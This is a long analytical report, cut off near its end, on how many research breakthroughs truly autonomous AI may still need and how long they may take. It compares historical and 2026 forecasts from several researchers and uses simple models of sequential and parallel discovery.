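# How long truly autonomous AI will take: a few breakthroughs or a generation of research

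## The question and how to turn discoveries into years

Autonomous AI pursues goals over long periods without people choosing its steps. In the stronger sense, it also finds its own problems and directs its own learning, as a scientist does. Researchers disagree about how much work remains before anyone can build such a system. Some think it will take a research community a generation or more. Others think a handful of new ideas would be enough, each requiring about as much work as a doctoral dissertation. A third group expects AI systems to do most of the remaining research themselves within a few years.

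A dissertation is one person's work on one idea and usually takes three to six years. A community effort involves thousands of people who share tools and tests and criticise one another's results over decades. John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, took part in both. Nilsson (2012) recounts in *John McCarthy* that McCarthy arrived at Princeton in September 1949 with no thesis topic, started a notebook of ideas, settled on a problem in partial differential equations within the year and finished in 1951. He later founded a laboratory at Stanford, where a much larger group built much of its own equipment and software. People affiliated with the laboratory have won sixteen Turing Awards, the highest prize in computing.

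A few breakthroughs could take as long as a generation of research if each depends on the one before. Five dissertations of three to six years each, written one after another, take 15 to 30 years. The upper end of that range matches an intellectual generation, the 25 to 30 years in which one cohort of researchers trains, does its work and gives way to the next. Five students working in parallel would finish within six years. Two people could therefore agree about the size of the missing ideas and still differ by decades in their forecasts, because they disagree about the order in which the ideas can come. Counting by dissertations may also give too short an estimate, because three to six years is the time it takes to work out an idea that someone has already chosen, and researchers may spend much of the wait for a discovery pursuing the wrong ideas.

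### McCarthy's range

At the end of 1972 McCarthy wrote notes justifying continued funding of AI research by DARPA, the US defence research agency. He wrote that nobody was close to building a machine with all the human abilities, and that nobody could say definitely how far away it was, because researchers had not yet fully identified the main problems. He was sure that the work needed at least one major stroke of genius. After that, a few years might be enough, or many successive discoveries might have to follow. He put the total time at "between five years and five hundred years".

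McCarthy repeated the point to the same agency the following May. In *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), he wrote that nobody understood intelligence well enough to define a development programme with a substantial chance of producing high intelligence in a specific time. He compared the slow progress of AI theory with that of genetics before the DNA breakthrough.

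Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced the best-known version of McCarthy's estimate to a 1977 article. In it, McCarthy asked for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and again gave a range of five to 500 years. Muehlhauser found no earlier use of that range, but the 1972 notes show that McCarthy was using it about five years before the article. The notes also suggest that he had changed his mind since 1963, when, according to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Muehlhauser cites, he founded the Stanford project with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

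McCarthy's range is nearly useless as a forecast because, 54 years later, almost any outcome would still fit it. His reason for giving it is more useful. He could describe a short path and a long one, but he had no evidence about how many discoveries either required.

### What is to be built

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. In *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (2024), an explainer that IBM revised in July 2026, Bergmann and Downie require a system to match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task, and they note that academics have not agreed on what would qualify. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) requires programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. Because of this price condition,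 a system could meet the first definition years before it met the second.

General AI is also different from autonomous AI. An AI could answer any question an expert can and still do nothing until asked. The dispute about autonomous AI centres on four abilities, and people also disagree about whether the systems of 2026 still lack them.

- **Memory** is keeping what happened and using it later. A family doctor remembers in November that a patient reacted badly to a drug in the spring, and prescribes something else.
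- **Growth** is the ability of a system to go on learning and reorganising what it knows after its makers have finished building it. A child who can add comes to see multiplication as repeated addition, and from then on understands both differently. Machine-learning researchers work on a narrower version under the name continual learning: lasting learning from new experience without the loss of old skills.
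- **Symbolic reasoning** is drawing conclusions by explicit rules over symbols, as in logic, algebra or a formal proof. Someone who reads that a shop closes on public holidays, and knows that Monday is one, stays at home on Monday without having to find the door locked.
- **Autonomy** is acting towards a goal without step-by-step direction. Cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen is a good example: the cook has to find the pans, notice that there is no oil and change the plan. It comes from Grady Booch, a software engineer at IBM who expects general AI to take a few generations, in a published exchange of early 2023 with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

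We can't work out how many discoveries are needed by counting these abilities, because a single idea might supply two of them, or one ability might require several ideas.

### Seven discoveries, one a decade

In the same exchange, Marcus did not accept that general AI would need more than another 75 years. He argued that even if it took seven more discoveries, at one per decade, that would be 70 years and he would still be right. He chose both numbers as examples, without evidence, and the calculation below also uses them only as an illustration.

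Suppose first that each discovery must wait for the one before. Seven waits averaging ten years each add up to an expected 70 years. The spread depends on how the waits vary. The simplest assumption is that they are exponential, which means that the chance of success in any year stays the same however long the search has lasted. The standard deviation of one such wait equals its mean, here ten years. For seven independent waits the variances add, so the standard deviation of the total is 10 × √7, or about 26 years. There is an 80% chance that the total falls between roughly 39 and 105 years. Although the expected total is under 75 years, Marcus would win at 75 years only about 62% of the time.

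Now suppose that researchers can look for all seven at once, and that each takes ten years on average. With seven searches running, the first success comes after an average of 10/7 years, or about 17 months. Six searches remain, and the next success takes another 10/6 years, and so on down to the last search, which takes ten years by itself. The expected time until the last discovery is

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7) ≈ 26 years.

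The last two discoveries account for 15 of those 26 years. The chance of having all seven within 30 years is about 3% if they come in sequence and about 70% if researchers pursue them in parallel. Whether the work is likely to outlast a generation can therefore depend on this arrangement, even if the number and difficulty of the discoveries stay the same.

The number of ideas also matters much more in one case than in the other, as these expected times show (in years, with ten years on average for each idea):

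| Ideas missing | One after another | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 18 |
| 7 | 70 | 26 |
| 14 | 140 | 33 |

Needing fourteen ideas instead of seven adds 70 years if they must be found one after another, but less than seven years if researchers can search for them all at the same time. Doubling the rate of discovery halves every figure in the table, so seven ideas would take 35 years in sequence and 13 in parallel.

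The parallel figures generously assume seven teams working at once, each as good as the single team in the sequential case and each making one discovery a decade on average. If one research community of fixed size must split across the seven problems, and its total rate stays at one discovery a decade, the expected time is again 70 years, even though the problems are independent. Parallel work saves time only if there are enough researchers, or enough machines doing research, to staff it.

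Both calculations also treat the difficulty of each idea as known, though it never is. Davidson built a model without that assumption. Each breakthrough starts with a small chance of success in its first year, and the chance falls with each year of failure, because failure is evidence that the problem is hard. Davidson then compared models that needed one breakthrough with models that needed many, giving them all the same chance of producing general AI within the first hundred years of research. Requiring more breakthroughs made success less likely in the early decades and more likely later. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300 for the single-breakthrough version, and no general AI by 2020, the probability of reaching it by 2036 was 4.2% for one breakthrough and 6.9% for a hundred.

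A longer list raises the probability partly because Davidson held the hundred-year chance fixed, so whatever probability the early decades lost had to reappear later. The model also makes no assumption about how many of the hundred breakthroughs were still needed in 2020; perhaps only one was. Assuming that several independent breakthroughs are still needed may lower the figure. Davidson deliberately left out that assumption as too controversial, but the whole dispute depends on it. A long list of requirements drawn up in 1956 is little help in estimating the wait from today unless someone can also show how much of the list is left.

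### Four unknowns

How long truly autonomous AI will take depends on how many ideas are missing, whether they depend on one another, how fast researchers find them, and how long it takes to combine them.

There is no agreed count of the discoveries still needed. The forum post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, from November 2025, lists six problems: hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones), continual learning, learning from video, learning from little data, generalisation and reliability. Only continual learning plainly matches one of the four abilities above, and symbolic reasoning is not on the list. According to the post, general AI is as far off as "the time it takes to solve each one", which leaves unclear whether to add the times or take the longest. Marcus conceded in 2023 that he did not know how many important new ideas the field still needed.

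Dependence is harder to judge, because researchers discover some problems only after solving earlier ones. For example, in his research on common sense, McCarthy proposed a program in 1958 that would reason from statements about the world. He and Patrick Hayes then worked out a logic of actions and their effects, which ran into what McCarthy called the frame problem, the difficulty of stating which things an action changes and which it leaves alone. Nilsson explains that dealing with it required extending logic further to allow reasonable guesses. A second team could not have worked on that extension in 1958, because nobody had yet stated the problem in a usable form. If McCarthy was right in 1972 that the field had not identified its main problems, at least some of the work had to be done in sequence. How much of the remaining work must be done that way depends on how well researchers can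 now identify what is missing.

Marcus was encouraged about speed by genetics, which McCarthy had used as an example of slow progress. Oswald Avery showed in 1944 that genes consist of DNA. The structure of DNA followed in 1953, then the genetic code and the basics of gene expression in the 1960s, and by 1983 a method for copying DNA in the laboratory. Those five landmarks span 39 years, with gaps averaging about ten years, which matches Marcus's rate. However, he picked the landmarks with hindsight, and the count starts after the long period when most biologists thought genes were made of protein. Counting from Mendel's work in the 1860s would give a much slower rate. The example does show that the rate of discovery can change abruptly once a field drops a wrong idea. A constant ten years per discovery cannot represent such a change, or AI systems speeding up the research.

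Combining the parts takes additional time. Marcus and Booch disagreed about dates, but both saw assembling separate abilities into one working system as an unsolved problem, a "huge huge" one according to Marcus. If assembly takes ten years and can start only after the last discovery, the sequential estimate rises from 70 years to 80 and the parallel one from 26 to 36. That adds a seventh to the long estimate and more than a third to the short one, so assembly time matters most to people who expect the ideas to come quickly. Engineers may be able to start fitting the early parts together while others are still looking for the rest, and each year of overlap would shorten the total by a year.

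## The case that it will take a generation or more

Grady Booch thinks most of the problem is combining the parts of a mind into a whole. In his early 2023 exchange with Marcus, he expected astonishing progress within a few decades on reasoning and learning, and some breakthroughs in memory and in how machines represent the world, other people and themselves. He still put a complete artificial mind "a few generations" away, because nobody knows how to combine these parts. He thinks the difficulty lies in the architecture, meaning which components a system has, what they pass to one another, and which of them controls the system at a given moment, so more data and faster chips won't solve it.

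Booch's three intellectual generations, counted from 2023, end between 2098 and 2113. Marcus argued that general AI would arrive within 75 years, or by 2098, so their dates are closer than they sound. They differ more in what they are predicting. Booch's list for an artificial mind includes consciousness and subjective experience as well as reasoning, learning and planning. Marcus asked him whether he meant that general AI must be sentient, and said he saw no such need himself. Booch replied that he avoids the term AGI and prefers to speak of a spectrum of behaviours. An AI could pursue goals for years and direct its own learning without any inner experience, so part of Booch's wait may be for something that autonomy doesn't require.

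### Assembling the parts

Booch has studied many cognitive architectures, which are designs for a whole mind instead of a single skill, and has worked on one of his own. He sees remarkable progress since the 1950s in all the individual pieces, but no system that combines them into a whole mind. He also points out that biologists have mapped the entire nervous system of a common worm, yet nobody has built a convincing artificial worm from the map.

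A large group of American AI researchers reached a similar conclusion in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019). They wrote that researchers know how to develop individual capabilities but have no science of combining them. They did not know whether the best design would be one uniform system, a fixed set of modules, or modules that rearrange themselves over time. They also did not know how a component that works with symbols should exchange information with one that uses statistics or neural networks. They proposed a "science of integration", possibly with a formal language for describing designs, so that researchers could analyse and compare them systematically.

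In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* (2018), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded several robot companies, explained why it is hard to connect a program's symbols to anything outside the program. He described a program that is told that every cat is a mammal and that Fluffy is a cat, and infers that Fluffy is a mammal. The program would work equally well if its programmer replaced "cat" and "mammal" with g0537 and g0083. It is like someone who knows no Korean and has only a Korean dictionary written in Korean. The system needs perception to tie its symbols to things and events, and Brooks thought neural networks were still a long way from supplying that link. Models that take in both pictures and text can now answer questions about what a photograph shows, which provides at least part of the link.

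The integration argument assumes that the parts will be separate. But a language model is a single network that translates, writes programs and does arithmetic, and nobody built those skills separately and joined them. Marcus called this an illusion of integration, which arises because the models can talk about so much. He said in 2023 that nobody could claim the problem was solved while a system couldn't even check its output against Wikipedia. Chatbots now look things up routinely, which meets that low standard. Much of Booch's integration problem disappears if one trained network can also acquire lasting memory and careful planning, but it remains if those need components of a different kind.

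Booch also appealed to evolution, which by his figures took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to people. He did not believe that engineers could do what remains in a few decades. But his figure is little guide to engineering, because the length of a search depends on the method. Natural selection was not aimed at producing an intelligent animal. It kept whatever helped organisms reproduce, could change a design only through stages that were each a living animal, and could not copy a solution from an unrelated species. Engineers can choose a goal, scrap a design and borrow someone else's. On the other hand, evolution ran an enormous number of trials at once, so an equally blind search in a laboratory might take even longer than 300 million years. Booch gives no way to estimate how long engineers will need from how long evolution took.

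Joseph Sifakis, who shared a Turing Award for work on automatically checking that computer systems are correct, describes an agent in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (September 2026) as a set of functions, such as perception, planning and decision-making, around a long-term memory that changes as the agent gains knowledge. The agent has to pursue two kinds of goal at once. A driverless car must avoid collisions at every moment, but it must also reach an address, which it couldn't do by staying safely parked. It can drop the second goal once it arrives.

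Sifakis disagrees with researchers who hope that an accurate model of the world, one that predicts what each action would lead to, will supply most of what an agent needs. A car could use such a model to predict what might happen if it overtakes, but it would still need a way to decide whether saving two minutes is worth the risk, which of two conflicting rules should give way, and when to abandon the trip. For these decisions, Sifakis wants explicit reasoning about goals and norms, combined with machine learning within a systems engineering framework.

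Sifakis is right that a forecast does not contain a preference, but it is less clear how much longer autonomous AI will take as a result. A chess program predicts the positions that each move could lead to, scores them and plays the move with the best prospects, so a scoring rule is enough to turn its predictions into choices. Deliberation could be a modest addition to a good predictor if researchers can train something similar for open-ended goals, but a very large one if nobody can produce a scoring rule that handles conflicts between values. Sifakis writes that there is "still a long way to go", but also that truly autonomous systems are achievable, and he gives no date.

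His standard is also higher than autonomy alone requires. For safety-critical uses he asks for failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in about 11,400 years of continuous operation. No person could demonstrate such a record, because working 2,000 hours a year for 40 years adds up to only 80,000 hours, and the standard allows one failure in 100 million. An AI might work unsupervised as well as people do long before anyone could certify it to that level.

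### Problems nobody has listed yet

Any list of missing parts may be too short. Booch said that with every step forward "we discover things we did not know we needed to know". McCarthy's frame problem was one such discovery.

Brooks supported the point with examples of research that took lifetimes. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them 99 years later. The physicist Rainer Weiss had sketched the successful method in 1967, but detection took another 48 years, even though lasers and computers were already in wide commercial use. Chemistry took millennia, even though anyone who could turn lead into gold would have become rich. For more than sixty years, people had been predicting that controlled nuclear fusion was forty years away. Brooks also cited P versus NP, a question in computer science that asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick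 to check is also quick to solve. It had been open for 47 years when he wrote, even though work on it requires only thinking. He suspected that human-level AI would be harder than fusion or chemistry and would take hundreds of years.

Brooks picked these cases because they were slow, while Marcus picked fast ones. Diffusion, a method for generating images, dates from 2015 and later spread through the field within months. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was invented in 2017 and was used almost universally by 2023. A fair estimate would start from a list of research problems that someone compiled before knowing how long each would take, and neither man has one. Gravitational waves are also an odd comparison because physicists knew roughly what to build after 1967 and needed decades to make it sensitive enough, whereas Booch complains that AI researchers don't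 yet know what to build.

Brooks has better evidence in the history of his own field. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of its founders, set out five areas for research: search, three ways of controlling search (pattern recognition, learning and planning), and induction. Pattern recognition and learning have since grown far beyond aids to search, and Brooks accepted that his own list might soon look just as dated. By his count, researchers had also abandoned neural networks three times before the revival that began in 2006. So experts are poor at naming what is missing, but problems can also drop off their lists. Sifakis recalls that for decades machines could not reliably recognise a pedestrian, a spoken command or a handwritten note, until advances in machine learning dealt with all three problems. The possibility of unlisted problems is a good reason to expect the wait could be very long, but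 not to settle on an estimate of hundreds of years.

Brooks reasoned in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019) that a general AI ought to be able to drive a car, so general AI cannot come before a car that drives itself anywhere. Chris Urmson, the former leader of Google's driverless car project, expected such cars to join the roads over the next 30 to 50 years, which would rule out general AI before about 2049. Brooks himself had said 2200 in a survey of 18 experts whose average was 2099, and by 2019 he preferred 2300.

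The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion can't be more certain than the driving forecast. Urmson also expected small deployments within five years, so part of his range allowed time for the cars to spread. By 2025 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driverless taxis in five major American cities. Brooks objected in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, in mid-2026, that these cars don't really drive themselves. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers have left open. The cars also caused traffic jams lasting several hours in San Francisco on 4 July 2026.

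Brooks has a point, because people still choose some of the steps. But a taxi that drives itself most of the time and occasionally asks for help is a lot of progress for the first six years of a 30-to-50-year forecast.

### What people still supply

*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) lists 17 things that people contribute to a generative AI model, including the training data, the number of layers in the network, the choice of problems, the feedback and the prompt. It lists only one contribution by the model, which is to adjust the network's numerical parameters in small steps that reduce its errors. Herbert Roitblat calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt" and compares crediting the model with a success to congratulating a marathon runner who drove to within a few feet of the finish and walked across. He thinks a system can't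 be autonomous until it can frame problems and judge answers for itself.

Roitblat argues that the hardest thing people supply is insight, and illustrates this with a puzzle. Cut two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard, which leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover them? A program could try one arrangement after another, but even the full board has more than 12 million, and a failed attempt doesn't show whether the next is any closer. Anyone who notices that each domino must cover one square of each colour can see that the answer is no, because opposite corners have the same colour and removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Roitblat thinks that AI research itself has advanced through such insights. Researchers knew that networks with several layers could solve harder problems than those with one, but they could not train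 them until several people worked out how to pass errors back through the layers.

Roitblat believed current models could repeat such insights from their training text but could not solve an insight problem with no known answer. He was wrong, at least in mathematics, where AI systems have since proved results that nobody had proved before.

His count of 17 to one is also weaker than it looks. A child doesn't choose the number of neurons in her brain, how they change or the language her parents speak. Adults set most of her early problems and correct her answers, but nobody concludes from this that she will never think for herself. Automatic search can already set some of the items on Roitblat's list, such as the number of layers. The items that matter most for autonomy are choosing which problems to work on and deciding what counts as a solution, and a system could take those over without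 having designed its own network.

Roitblat also doesn't claim that eliminating the debt will take a generation. He thinks that nobody can predict when the necessary insights will come and that progress may seem to have stalled until one does. Once they have arrived, he writes, general intelligence may be only a small step away. His view is equally compatible with decades of waiting and with a few good ideas arriving soon.

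### Growing a system from a seed

Kristinn Thórisson, a computer scientist at Reykjavik University, thinks the problem is how researchers work. In 2017 he argued that they build AI systems the way a bricklayer builds a house. They choose a task, analyse it, devise a solution, write the program and check the result. The designers of a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, study the rooms it will clean, anticipate how those rooms vary and write rules to handle the differences. Only the designers understand the task, so they have to redesign the robot when it encounters something they did not foresee.

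He would start instead from a small "seed" of a few built-in drives and just enough knowledge to begin learning. The system would grow by acquiring everything else from experience and rebuilding its own ways of learning as it went. To do this, it must find the knowledge it needs on its own, inspect its own workings well enough to judge and change them, and manage without engineers reprogramming it. A protected core would stay fixed so that its designers could still predict in broad terms how it would behave.

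Thórisson doubts that anyone can build such a system by perfecting one skill at a time. A round stone, a melon and an orange all roll downhill, so a designer who knows only that something must roll has very little idea what to build. Each extra requirement rules out some designs, and an intelligence with human range has to meet a vast number of requirements. Researchers who set out to build the best possible chess player have almost nothing to guide them towards the few designs that could also learn to cook or do an unfamiliar job, so they will probably build a machine that plays only chess. If he is right, a long record of success at separate skills is a poor measure of how much work is left on a system that can grow.

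The argument fits the chess programs of the 1990s better than it fits language models. Training on text about almost every subject imposes many requirements at once, much as Thórisson recommended, but engineers did this by enlarging a conventional, hand-designed system. His argument about growth has held up better, since most models still stop changing internally after release, though that doesn't show that growth needs a seed. Thórisson presented his principles as hypotheses to test and said that the new method needed much more work.

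### The size of the effort

In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck. Here's How to Move It Forward*, a 2017 article in the New York Times, Marcus argued that no single academic laboratory was large enough to build all the separate components AI needed. Companies had the staff and money, he wrote, but concentrated on narrow commercial problems. He wanted an international project modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

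Gil and Selman made a similar request to the US government in their 2019 roadmap. They proposed national research centres, each spanning several universities, with ten-year funding to support about 100 faculty, 200 engineers and 500 students, a total of 8,000 person-years. They also proposed laboratories inside working institutions such as hospitals and schools, with about 50 permanent AI researchers and 100 specialists in the relevant field. Their other proposals were shared data and software and a series of public challenges, each building on the last.

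Memory was one of their main concerns. The systems of 2019 mostly kept the general patterns they found in their training examples and discarded the examples. The roadmap called for systems that would also remember whole episodes with their context, as people do, so that they could learn from a single case by analogy and point to the experience behind a decision. In one of its imagined scenarios, a diabetic called Jane has had the same health assistant for years, and it works out that she is allergic to sesame by connecting her symptoms with recent changes in her diet.

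The roadmap also wanted systems that could look after themselves, since the leading ones then needed hundreds or thousands of engineers to build, tune and maintain. It set milestones at five, ten and fifteen years:

| Target date | Memory | Self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Combines knowledge from different tasks and tracks how certain it is | At least 20% of maintenance and extension happens through users' dealings with the system |
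| 2029 | Draws on several sources, judges their quality and identifies gaps | At least 80% happens this way, with engineers needed only periodically |
| 2034 | Adapts easily to new tasks and separates firm memories from reconstructions and imagined futures | Engineers step in only on request |
| 2040 | Keeps a lifetime of experience and reorganises it as needed | The system runs for years, learning continually with little or no help from its designers |

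The last row describes much of what this report means by memory and growth, and 2040 is only 21 years after the roadmap appeared. But the organisers set out to plan the next 20 years of research and the participants fitted their goals to that period, so the roadmap is not evidence that the work needs two decades. It also included a request for large and lasting federal funding for the community that wrote it. It does show that many experienced researchers thought the remaining work would need large teams with steady support. They misjudged who would do that work, because they expected industry to produce only limited innovations without answers from basic academic research. Companies have since built most of the leading models.

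### Why people underestimate the difficulty

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has tried to explain why AI researchers so often expect success too soon. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) she identifies four fallacies:

- **Narrow success is a step towards general intelligence.** Mitchell borrows a comparison from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who credited it to his brother: it is like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.
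- **What is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines.** Computers beat the world's best chess players decades ago, while walking down a crowded pavement remained difficult for robots.
- **Human words describe what programs do.** A programmer who calls a routine "understand", or a test "reading comprehension", can come to believe that the machine understands or comprehends. The computer scientist Drew McDermott named such labels "wishful mnemonics" in 1976.
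- **Intelligence is all in the brain.** If thinking depends on having a body, emotions and a social life, software that imitates only the brain's reasoning will leave out much of what makes people intelligent.

These are good reasons to distrust a confident short forecast, but they don't make a long one correct. The same mistakes can also make a forecast too long. Mitchell listed holding a conversation among the things that people do without much thought but that are hardest for machines, and within two years millions of people were conversing with chatbots. The monkey comparison depends on trees and rockets having nothing in common, which is less plausible for a language model that improves at many tasks at once as engineers enlarge it. And an AI that does only intellectual work may need a body less than a robot does.

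Robots fit Mitchell's account better. In 2026 Brooks wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated a robot, even in a laboratory, that could find its way around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He knows the problem well, because one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes.

### What they say in 2026

Marcus still rejects short forecasts, and in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* he said that general AI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. That prediction rules out only the earliest dates, and it fits his earlier view that general AI may well come this century.

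In 2023 Booch expected the next few decades to bring great progress in three kinds of reasoning: induction, which generalises from cases; deduction, which draws out what must follow; and abduction, which finds the best explanation for an observation. In a February 2026 episode of the podcast Oxide and Friends, *Software Engineering Past, Present, and Future with Grady Booch*, he called language models unreliable narrators that cannot do abductive reasoning. According to a summary of the episode, he conceded that they can do induction and deduction, but said that their architecture rules out abduction because they have no theory to build from. This is hard to reconcile with the daily work of coding agents, because working out from an error message what has gone wrong in a program is abduction, whatever goes on inside the model. In an interview with The Pragmatic Engineer the same month, Booch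 also argued that software engineers will remain very much in demand.

Brooks has changed his mind too, though towards later dates. In 2018 he predicted that no robot would physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He now says this was far too optimistic. He still expects no AI with a continuing existence at the level of a mouse before 2030, no robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and none that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050. An AI with a continuing existence would not simply repeat the same day over and over, as he says current systems do. These are all "no earlier than" dates, so only an early success could prove them wrong.

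In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks wrote that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a really solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Two such ideas developed one after the other would take 20 to 40 years, so even a few missing discoveries could take a generation. However, that period begins when an idea starts to form, and some of the ideas that autonomous AI needs may already be ten years old.

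## The case that a few missing ideas would be enough

Marcus agreed with Booch that AI lacks important ideas, but disagreed that finding them must take generations. He argued that alchemy became a well-developed chemistry fairly quickly once chemists had the basic idea behind the periodic table, much as biology sped up after Avery linked genes to DNA. AI might move even faster, because people can try new ideas in software without building a factory, and good ideas now spread through the field within months. Even if AI first needed a new kind of chip, he thought that might take thirty years instead of a hundred.

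However, a great deal of work can come before the key idea. Dmitri Mendeleev could work out the periodic table he published in 1869 because other chemists had spent about a century isolating elements and measuring their weights, which gave him some sixty elements to arrange. Marcus thought in 2023 that AI researchers already had enough data and almost enough computing power, but lacked new ideas and large databases of knowledge in a form that machines can reason with.

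### Predicting the world without its pixels

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that AI still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs", but gives no date. He is working on one of these, a world model, which predicts the next state from the present state and a given action.

Language models learn by predicting the next word, which is manageable because they can give a probability to every item in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. The same approach fails for video, since even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Most of the detail is also unpredictable, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun wants a system to ignore such details, just as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature without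 tracking individual molecules.

His design has two networks that learn together. An encoder, E, turns each observation x into a shorter list of numbers, its representation. A predictor, P, takes the representation of the present and an action a, and estimates the representation of what comes next. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error

‖P(E(xₜ), aₜ) − E(xₜ₊₁)‖²,

which is the squared distance between the predicted representation and the actual one.

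The system can reach zero error without learning anything if the encoder outputs all zeros for every input, because the predictor then only has to output zeros too. LeCun calls this collapse. To prevent it, engineers must also train the encoder to keep as much information about the observation as it can, so that it discards only what the predictor can't use. Some related methods generate false examples and train the network to give them a high error and real data a low one.

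Once a system has a world model, it can plan by optimisation. The user specifies a target state, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted result is closest to it. A robot asked to put a cup on a shelf would simulate a series of movements, measure how far the predicted result is from the goal, adjust the movements and repeat, all before it moves. LeCun thinks this would let the system handle situations nobody had trained it for. If it could also estimate how reliable its predictions were, it could choose to try actions whose results it could predict least reliably. He compares this to eight-month-old babies, who drop one toy after another from a highchair and watch them fall. The world model might then be a single idea that supplies both planning and some of what growth requires.

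But LeCun's proposal contains more than one unsolved problem. People don't plan a house move as a series of muscle movements, so he wants a hierarchy of models in which lower levels predict details over seconds and higher levels predict broad outcomes over months. He leaves open how a system would decide which level to use.

The results so far are modest. A robot running V-JEPA 2, a model of this type from LeCun's former employer Meta, followed commands to move specific objects it hadn't seen before, according to the Transformer article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Planning with such models still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. Language models already carry out many long and complicated tasks without supervision, which weakens LeCun's claim that they can't plan.

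Language models may also need no new design to form a world model. Learning to predict the next word can produce one, though not always an accurate one. In 2022 researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. In a later study, models gave nearly flawless driving directions in New York, but their internal map of the city was full of impossible routes.

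### One or two breakthroughs

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks language models will be a key component of general AI, and his only doubt is whether they will be enough. In January he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that "one or two more big breakthroughs" may be needed. He named four problems: continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of the context window (the material a model can take into account at once), and long-term reasoning and planning. Since that is more problems than breakthroughs, he must expect either that one idea will solve several of them or that improvements to known methods will deal with the rest.

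By April, Demis Hassabis put the chance that any big idea was missing at about 50%, and he did not think more than two were, according to Y Combinator's recorded interview, *Demis Hassabis*. In line with that estimate, DeepMind puts about half of its research effort into scaling and half into innovation, he says in *The future of intelligence*, Versolexis' transcript of another conversation.

Memory is the problem he explains most fully. People can hold about seven digits in mind at once, while a model's context window may hold a million tokens (word fragments or small pieces of video). But engineers currently put everything into that window, including what is unimportant or wrong. A million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of live video, so an assistant that watched its owner's waking life for a month would need about 1.4 billion. Even with unlimited storage, it would have to find the right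 piece for each decision, which takes computation. The brain seems to do this better by replaying important episodes during sleep and merging them with what it already knows. DeepMind used replay in 2013 in a program that learned to play Atari games, but nobody has found a way to make a large model absorb new experience like this after release.

In January 2025 Hassabis had listed reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory and consistency, as quoted in the forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*. Reasoning, memory and consistency were still on his list in April 2026. His dates nevertheless came closer during the year, as later reports in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) and 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) also record:

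| 2026 | Hassabis's estimate for general AI | Years this implies | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 | Kantrowitz |
| April | About 2030 | 2030 | Y Combinator |
| May | About 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029–2030 | Axios |
| June | Three to five years | 2029–2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| October | Two to three years | 2028–2029 | 澎湃新闻 |

The late end of Hassabis's range moved by more than six years in nine months. In May he attributed his confidence to signs that the industry had found the right technical path, and pointed to the progress of AI agents. *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026) notes that it is unclear what specific technical progress led to the October estimate. 澎湃新闻 links the estimate partly to Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company, which plans its first human trial by the end of 2026. Better drug design would be little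 evidence that anyone has solved memory or continual learning.

His definition may also have shifted. In January he required the abilities of the greatest scientists and artists, such as inventing general relativity or a new genre of art, plus the physical skill of an athlete. The October reports mention only the full range of human cognitive abilities. A good test he offers for the creative part is to describe to a system a beautiful game that takes minutes to learn and lifetimes to master, and see whether it invents Go. He said in April that current systems clearly could not. He added that the systems may not be missing anything, and that a sufficiently creative person might already get such a result from them.

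### Learning that never stops

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He and his former student Khurram Javed have started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. His main complaint is that the models' weights, the numbers that store what they have learned, don't change once the models are in use.

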